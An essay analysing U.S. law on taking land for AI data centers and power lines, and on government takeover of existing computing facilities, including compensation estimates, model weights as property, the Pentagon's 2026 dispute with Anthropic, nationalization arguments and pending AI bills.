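Under section 216 of the Federal Power Act, the federal government can approve a power line that a state has rejected or left undecided for more than a year. The Energy Department must first designate a corridor of national interest, and federal energy regulators can then permit a line there. This power depends on congestion or shortage on the grid and does not require an emergency declaration. The company that receives the permit can condemn private land along the route.

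### Private companies and public use

Most of these takings benefit private companies, so owners can argue that the takings fail the public-use requirement. The leading case is *Kelo v. New London* (2005). In 2000 the city of New London, Connecticut, approved a plan to redevelop about 90 acres beside a research center that the drug company Pfizer was building. The city hoped for more than 1,000 jobs and higher tax revenue. Susette Kelo and eight other owners refused to sell, and nobody claimed their houses were in bad condition.

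The Supreme Court ruled for the city 5–4. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that promoting economic development is a long-accepted function of government, and that a city may pursue it through a carefully considered plan even if private developers end up with the land. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote the city needed, added that courts should strike down a taking meant to favor a particular private party, with only incidental benefits to the public. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned in dissent that any property could now be taken for someone expected to use it more productively. The developers never built the project on Kelo's street, and Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving.

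A city that condemned houses for an AI company's data center could cite *Kelo*, but its argument about jobs would be weaker than the one in that case. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) estimated that the Paducah partnership would create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) puts the cost at $100 billion, or about $167 million for each permanent job. The city would have to rely more on tax revenue, and Kennedy's test would be a problem if officials had picked the company before they wrote the plan.

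State law is often the bigger obstacle. Stevens noted that states were free to set stricter limits, and more than 40 did so after the ruling. Many of these laws still allow takings of "blighted" property, a term some states define loosely. Virginia, the country's largest data center market, has one of the strictest laws. Its voters amended the state constitution in 2012 to bar takings whose main purpose is private gain, jobs, tax revenue or economic development.

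The same Virginia amendment treats a utility's taking of land for authorized utility service as a public use. Georgia's 2006 law also counts taking land for public utilities as a public use, but not taking it for economic development. These exceptions made sense for lines that serve whole towns, but they also mean that a law passed to prevent another *Kelo* gives little protection to a farmer in the path of a line whose main customer is a data center.

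A power line built for one customer is the hardest case. If a utility wants to take land for a line that ends at a single data center, it can argue that it must serve everyone who asks and that others may connect later. The landowner can answer that a company with billions to spend should buy its route like anyone else. The landowner's argument is stronger if the data center will own the line or if nobody else could practically use it.

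State reforms do not bind the federal government when it condemns land under its own laws. In 2006, President George W. Bush directed federal agencies not to take property merely to advance the economic interests of private parties, but a later president can revoke that order without Congress. *Kelo* would make a federal taking for a data center easier to defend as a public use, particularly if the armed forces used the computers, though the agency would still need a statute authorizing the taking.

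### Local opposition and the Memphis lawsuit

In *70% of Americans don't want data centers built nearby*, Collins (2026) reported in July that landowners were facing eminent domain for data center infrastructure. The 70% figure measures opposition to having a data center nearby, not opposition to power lines or to the technology itself, but it is high enough to worry local officials asked to approve a data center.

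In the summer of 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. The Army now requires bidders for base land to assess local opposition and explain how they would respond to it.

Building data centers on military bases avoids the need to take homes, but it can still affect people nearby. Nieberg found that one parcel the Army was considering at Fort Hood, Texas, lay within half a mile of homes and businesses. In *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (2026), Representative Veronica Escobar told the Army secretary that people in El Paso were worried about the data center's size, location, environmental effects and security. Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) raised similar questions about security and land use at Air Force bases.

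In one dispute, the federal government has sided with a data center developer in court. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI under the Clean Air Act over generators near Southaven, Mississippi, that power its data center in neighboring Memphis, Tennessee. *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026) quotes a September 1 motion in which government lawyers asked to join the case. They argued that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to shut down a facility needed for AI "that supports the Department of War's military operations".

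The government made that claim as a party in a lawsuit, to defend xAI's power supply. It did not ask for control of the site or invoke an emergency law. Judge Debra Brown had planned an October hearing on whether to stop the generators while the case continued. If the government later wanted priority access to xAI's computers, its lawyers could cite the motion as evidence that it already considered them important to defense. Opponents could also cite it to ask why such an important facility had needed no military contract for its power plant.

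### Whether to take land faster

Supporters of faster acquisition point out that a data center can go up in a year or two, while a long transmission line can take a decade, much of it spent on permits and disputes over the route. One landowner can delay power for millions of people. Quick possession, secured by a deposit, would let construction start while a jury decides the price, and the owner would keep the right to full compensation.

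They also have a defense argument that does not depend on AI. Sofi cites an estimate that the area served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, contains 55 percent of American titanium capacity and 31 percent of steel capacity. Those factories would need much more electricity in a war. Planned data centers in the same region total 48.5 gigawatts, about 30 percent of its 2025 summer peak. This evidence supports building more power lines, but it also suggests that data centers could compete with weapons factories for electricity.

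The main argument against haste is that much of the demand may never appear. Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project before choosing a site, so forecasts can count it more than once. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centers added about $6.5 billion to one year's $16.4 billion bill for reserving power plants, with about $6.2 billion of that coming from data centers that were only forecast. The estimate shows how much customers can pay for demand that does not yet exist, but not that data centers alone caused the high prices. A price floor and ceiling limited the calculation, which also assumed that few new plants would open in response.

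A mistaken forecast does more lasting damage when a utility has taken land, because customers can get refunds but the Hollerans could not get their grown trees back. In March 2026 large technology companies pledged to pay the full cost of the power infrastructure they need, but landowners along the route were not part of the pledge. Sofi points out that nobody can enforce it across the whole system because no single regulator controls both the wholesale market and retail bills.

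Haste also raises the risk of low appraisals and expensive verdicts like those the Army faced at Oak Ridge. Today's developers have less excuse for haste, because federal land is available and private sellers compete for data centers. Quick possession is easier to justify for a transmission line than for a data center site. It is easier still after a regulator has found that the line would be needed even if some planned data centers never opened.

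## Taking over an existing computing facility

A government that cannot wait for a new data center might try to take over one that already has land, power and chips. No American court has ruled on such a takeover. The laws that come closest to covering one date from the First World War and the early Cold War, when Congress was thinking of shipyards, steel mills and munitions works.

Suppose the Defense Department wants a 100-megawatt data center for one year to run military AI systems. A property company owns the land and building. A finance company owns the 50,000 AI chips inside and leases them out. A cloud company rents the building and the chips, runs the machines and sells computing time. Its largest customer, an AI developer, keeps a model there and owns its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Hospitals, banks and universities use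 the other machines. The cloud company tells the department it has no spare capacity.

### In a declared war

The government's best statute would be 50 U.S.C. 82, which lets a president requisition a factory even if the owner has not refused a government order. Its definition of a factory ends with buildings used for "any process". Government lawyers would argue that a data center qualifies because it processes data, and that the law's equally broad definition of war material covers whatever arms makers need, including software. The owners would answer that the definition lists "process" after manufacture, assembly and construction, so Congress meant industrial work. They would add that a broader reading lets a president requisition a law firm as a factory.

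In wartime, the government could probably convince a court that a data center that trains military models is engaged in "production". In the Montgomery Ward case, two of three appeals judges decided that a chain of stores was, and such a data center is much closer to the war effort than a store.

10 U.S.C. 4882 also applies when war is only imminent, but it covers only plants that are equipped to manufacture arms or military supplies, or that could readily switch to making them. Whether it covers a data center may depend on what the data center does. Training a model could count as manufacturing, because it uses data and electricity to make something new, a file that the armed forces can install in a drone. Running a finished model for customers is harder to call manufacturing. The owners would also argue for a narrow reading because the law carries a prison term of up to three years, and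 courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly.

Under either law the government would probably get the chips along with the building, just as it would get leased machine tools in a factory. Taking the building would also give it possession of the drives that hold the weights, but not necessarily the right to use the weights.

### In a declared emergency

Declaring a national emergency without a war adds little. Section 2808's $100 million cap is too low for this facility, and the 1977 emergency powers law would matter only in a case such as a foreign fund owning the chips. The president could then freeze them, but the tariff ruling makes it doubtful that the government could also run them.

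The Communications Act is also poorly suited to taking over a data center. Servers give off radio waves, but the Act's emergency power over devices other than radio stations covers only those that could guide a ship or aircraft from more than five miles away. Its power over wire systems requires a war or threat of war, and a court would also have to accept that a data center is a communications facility.

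*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) ranked this Act among the "somewhat less promising" laws for overseeing AI, and the Defense Production Act and the 1977 law among the most promising. The ranking did not cover taking possession of a facility, which is harder to justify than oversight. A Lawfare analysis of whether a president could make companies submit new models for vetting dismissed both the Communications Act and the 1977 law fairly quickly.

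### With neither war nor emergency

In peacetime the government would have to rely on 50 U.S.C. 3816, the 1948 law on companies that refuse or fail to fill military orders. A data center could easily be an "other facility" under that law, but it is less clear whether it produces "articles or materials." In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court decided that "articles" in a trade law meant material things and did not include digital files sent over the internet. The government would reply that the trade law had a different purpose, and that it could order the model delivered on a physical drive.

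Divided ownership gives each company a further defense, because the order must go to a company that operates a facility capable of producing the article. If the department orders a military model, the cloud company can say that it rents out machines and has never made a model, and the developer can say that it operates no plant. An order for computing time would go to the right company, but computing time looks like a service rather than an article. The government's best answer is that the developer controls the machines remotely and so in practice operates them. Even if that argument succeeded, an order of this size would face the law's 60-day wait.

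The government could also condemn the land and building through an ordinary lawsuit, if Congress had authorized the purchase. It would then own the building and its cooling equipment but not the chips, which the finance company owns and could remove.

### Cloud services under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act fits cloud computing much better because Title I covers "materials, services, and facilities". The Act defines facilities to include almost any building other than farms, churches and private homes, along with services related to the building's use. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government already uses priority orders for software and information technology.

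*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) argues that AI chips qualify too, because the critical infrastructure the Act protects has included "cyber-based" systems since 2003.

A priority order would require a cloud company to fill the Pentagon's orders first, but an allocation order might assign the Pentagon all of a facility's computing time for a year while the company kept running it. The government would cite the Defense Production Act's language letting the president allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The owners would answer that Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse in 1953, and that taking a facility's entire output for a year amounts to requisitioning it.

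Nobody knows which reading would prevail, because presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. In September 2026 Trump said that the Act and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI threats. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts warned nobody had tested such tools against the most advanced models.

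### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The government came closest to such a test in February 2026, in a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that barred the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

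On February 24 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's demands. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would otherwise declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it tailor its model to military needs. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) instead described invoking the Act as a way to use the software without the company's consent.

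Rozenshtein's analysis depends on that difference. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that it was changing only the terms of sale, which the allocation power might allow. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the Pentagon was demanding a new product. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

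An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could argue that training choices are a form of speech, and that the First Amendment bars the government from forcing it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled that question. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, though the government relied on a weaker law.

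The uncertainty gave the Pentagon leverage. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who observed that the possibility of using a power can be enough to get a result. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to this use of the Act. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Warren's warning that such use would destroy the Act's bipartisan support.

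Anthropic did not give way, and by Friday, February 27, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that this label had historically applied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued over these measures in California and Washington, D.C., so neither court had to decide what the Defense Production Act allows.

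In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on March 26, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". The military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On August 27 Lin blocked the designation permanently and ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also cited the earlier threat as evidence. By seeking to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, the government treated the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a saboteur.

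On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a separate law on supply chain security. The majority held that this law does not require bad motive by the company. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and its contractors' defense work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

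Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

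According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit said judges should resolve ambiguity in the supply chain law in the government's favor because national security is involved. A judge who read section 3816 the same way would probably count a data center as an "other facility". The owners would reply that refusing to buy from a company is a much smaller step than taking over its property, and that the Supreme Court gave Trump no such deference over tariffs.

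### What a year would cost

AI hardware prices change quickly and companies rarely publish their leases, so the estimate below assumes round figures for a newly built facility.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Power use | 50,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking |
| Cost per chip, with its share of servers and networking | $50,000 |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $12 million per megawatt |
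| Working life | 5 years for the chips, 20 for the building |
| Return that investors expect | 10 percent a year on the purchase cost |
| Market rent, including power and staff | $2.50 per chip per hour |
| Share of hours that the cloud company sells | 80 percent |
| Electricity | $70 per megawatt-hour, at full load all year |
| Staff and maintenance | $40 million a year |

On these assumptions, the chips cost $2.5 billion and the building $1.2 billion, a total of $3.7 billion. The cloud company collects about $876 million a year in rent. During a takeover, the government would pay for electricity ($61 million) and for staff and maintenance ($40 million), so the market rent for the facility alone is about $775 million a year.

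The owners could argue for a higher figure, $930 million a year, based on their costs. That includes $500 million in depreciation on the chips, $60 million in depreciation on the building, and $370 million for a 10 percent return on $3.7 billion. A court would probably prefer the rental figure, because market value is the normal measure of compensation.

The result depends most on the assumed market rent and the lifespan of the chips. If the market rent is $2 an hour, the rental figure falls to about $600 million. If chips last only three years, the cost figure rises to about $1.26 billion. The owners could not directly claim the fall in the chips' resale price during the year, because the Supreme Court rejected that measure in the Kimball laundry case. But they could argue that a short-term renter would have to pay for much of the fall through a higher rent. If the government's own buying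 had driven up chip rents, the government could ask the court to exclude that part of the increase, as in the case of the requisitioned tug.

Most of the money would go first to the cloud company, which would still owe rent to the property and finance companies if its leases survived. The cloud company could also seek compensation for lost customers, but its claim would be weaker than the Kimballs' if it had moved those customers to another data center. The hospitals and banks would probably receive nothing for the disruption.

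A takeover would therefore save the government little, if anything, compared with renting the same machines for $876 million. The advantage would be that the government could be certain of getting them. If it stayed for five years, it would pay more than the facility cost to build.

### Model weights as property

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case on when the government must pay for taking trade secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected when Congress let the agency use the data for competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property under the Fifth Amendment if state law protects it, because its value depends on keeping it from others.

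Monsanto could claim compensation only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. It had no claim for later submissions because it knew how the agency could use the data when it chose to seek approval. The Court also refused to block the program, since Monsanto could sue for compensation afterward.

A model's weights probably qualify as trade secrets, because developers spend heavily to create them and guard them closely. If the government copied them, the developer would keep its own copy but lose exclusive control. Compensation might be a license fee if the government kept the weights secret and used them only for military work. One benchmark for that fee would be the price of an ordinary Pentagon contract, such as Anthropic's, worth up to $200 million. If the government gave the weights to a rival or let them leak, the loss could approach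 the model's entire commercial value.

Under *Monsanto*, the terms of voluntary testing also matter. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that on June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government early access to their most advanced models for up to a month. A developer that agreed to let the government keep and use a model could have no claim later, while a promise of confidentiality from the government would strengthen a claim.

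Congress could try to make such terms a condition of selling AI models. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, would help a developer challenge that condition, because the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a benefit the government can grant in exchange for the owner's property. The Court also held that the government must pay for movable goods it takes, just as it must for land, which would help the owner of the chips.

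At the end of the year, the government could return the building and the chips and delete its copies of the weights, but it could not restore secrecy, because the people who had studied the weights would still know what they had learned.

### What could go wrong after the takeover

Most of the people who know how to run the data center work for the cloud company, and the government could not force them to stay. It could try to keep them by leaving their pay and managers unchanged, as the Army did in the 1940s. But AI engineers could easily find other jobs, and some might leave because they object to military work.

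The software would be just as hard to replace. A cloud company usually runs its login, scheduling and billing systems from several locations. If officials cut the data center's outside connections for security, the machines might stop accepting jobs. If the developer had encrypted the weights and kept the keys elsewhere, the government would have the weights but could not decrypt them.

Even working weights might not do what the military wanted. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into models that the government had already installed in its national security systems. A copy in government hands should therefore keep running without the company's help, but it would also keep its built-in limits. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Changing that behavior would take retraining, which the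 developer's own staff would be best able to do.

The facility's other customers would need time to move their data. Taking possession of the building would not give officials a right to read those customers' records, such as a hospital's, so they would need to keep the records separate. The government could reduce these problems by taking only the developer's machines, since section 82 allows it to requisition part of a factory.

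The facility would use 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, probably bought under a contract in the cloud company's name. The utility might have the right to cut the supply at peak times or to end the contract if someone else took control. A requisition order would therefore need to cover the power contract, much as the 1941 Air Associates order let the War Department use the company's existing contracts. An operator that relied on its own generators would also need valid air permits.

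American seizure laws would not let officials take a building in another country. Google, for instance, already runs a data center in Hamina, Finland, and plans to invest €13 billion in the country over two years, according to IBTimes UK. If the developer stored a copy of its model at such a site, it could keep serving customers from there. The president could give orders to the American parent company, but Finland would control the site, and the company might be divided between two legal systems, as Nexperia was.

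### Other ways to get computing power

| Method | What the government gets | Main weakness | Cost in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Computing time, with the company's staff and support | The company can refuse or restrict uses | About $876 million a year |
| Priority order | A place ahead of other customers | Uncertain for products the company does not offer | The contract price |
| Equity stake | Votes, information and a share of any profits | No computing time unless the company agrees to provide it | Depends on the size of the stake |
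| Security requirements | Better protection against theft and sabotage | No computing power | Mostly paid by the company, unless the government helps |
| Government-built facility | Full ownership and a free choice of operator | Years of construction | About $3.7 billion, plus running costs |
| Takeover | The machines, quickly | Staff, software, customers and lawsuits | About $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion a year, plus running costs |

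A priority order gives the government most of what it would want from a takeover while leaving the experienced operator in place. Its weakness is that the Act's main powers are due to expire on December 11.

The government could avoid the legal problem by building its own capacity. Dodge proposed in 2024 using the Defense Production Act, and money from its fund, to buy chips for a public cloud. The fund would cover only a small facility. At $50,000 per chip, the $588 million that Congress gave the fund in fiscal year 2024 would have bought fewer than 12,000 chips, about a quarter of those in the example.

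The government does not need to own the machines if its main worry is theft of the model weights. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat security at the leading AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions. A takeover might make security worse at first, because the new staff would not know the systems.

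The government has also influenced AI companies without using any of these methods. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the administration used export controls against Anthropic. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, until the administration approved a broad launch in July. Trump's June order expressly created no licensing power, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October.

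### Whether to nationalize AI companies

The security case for nationalization is that a private company might control something as dangerous as a weapon and be unable to protect it or unwilling to stop using it. Contracts require the company's consent, and a fine may not deter a company that expects enormous profits. If a developer fails, its creditors could also sell model weights that the government wants to keep secure.

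Some supporters are more concerned with who holds power. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that the public should use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies from their owners without paying them. Existing law doesn't allow a taking under that Act, or any taking without payment. The owners might still receive little if the companies' debts and legal liabilities exceeded their value, as the British government suggests could happen with British Steel.

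The opposite concern is that a takeover would rescue the owners. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of talking about government intervention to shift their legal liabilities, such as copyright claims, and to secure their finances. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) notes that both companies' chief executives want more government involvement but neither has called for nationalization. The newspaper was responding partly to the Five Star Movement, an Italian party that had called for state-run AI, and pointed out that Italy could keep control of its data by using private Italian or European companies.

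Opponents do not trust the government with this much power. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the proposals to calls for central control during earlier technological revolutions. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for giving the government stakes in private companies.

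The Anthropic dispute supports the opponents on one important point, because an administration with the power to take over AI companies could have used it to punish Anthropic for its speech. But the dispute is less relevant to a case where a company has lost control of a dangerous model, because a government with no power to act quickly would also be a risk.

A power to control one facility for a short time could deal with a stolen or malfunctioning model while leaving the owners in place. Nationalizing whole companies goes much further than that risk requires. Temporary control would not satisfy people who mainly object to private wealth or influence.

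### A statute written for computing facilities

Rozenshtein argues that Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. Baker thinks that if Congress wants the Defense Production Act to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily sell, it should say so clearly. Their reasoning applies more strongly to a takeover, which is a larger intrusion than a compulsory order.

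A statute could let the government take temporary control of a computing facility in two situations. In the first, the country is at war or under armed attack, the armed forces need computing power, and neither a contract nor a priority order can supply it in time. In the second, someone has stolen a dangerous model or the operator has lost control of it, and the operator cannot or will not respond. A judge could review either condition within days, because each depends on facts that the government would have to document.

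The law would also have to answer the questions that the older statutes leave open:

- Which property the order covers, including leased chips, software, encryption keys and power contracts.
- How long control lasts. Australia limits each authorization for its cyber specialists to 20 days.
- Who pays the owners, and how much they receive at the start.
- How other customers recover their data.
- Whether officials may copy or change the weights, and how they must prove that they have deleted every copy.

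A narrow law could also restrain a president. Under Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel case, a president who ignored limits Congress had set for this exact situation would have a very weak legal position. Today, government lawyers can claim that Congress has never considered data centers.

There are good reasons not to pass a new law on taking over computing facilities. A president may be more willing to use a clear power than to defend a doubtful reading of a 1948 law, and emergency powers tend to last. Companies might also move their computers abroad to avoid the new law. These are reasons to give it a short expiration date and a high threshold for use, but without it the existing statutes would remain unclear, and a president could already try to use them.

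### Bills pending in December 2026

None of the main AI bills pending in early December 2026 would let the government take possession of a computing facility. The closest is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Officials could not run the system themselves.

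The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Models that the operator offers to others are covered only if they also earned at least $500 million in the previous year. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the data center in the example would reach the $100 million threshold in about 33 days. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, about eight times the facility's daily rent. A company that obeyed would probably receive no compensation for lost business if courts followed the Supreme Court's ruling on the gold mines the government closed in 1942.

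The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model. The bill would therefore let the government delay a model's release but not take over the machines that run it.

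Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends in January. Otherwise its prospects will depend on a new Congress with Democratic majorities and on a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for some AI rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

The annual defense bill has a better chance of becoming law soon. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December congressional leaders agreed to add three AI chip measures to the bill, which would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
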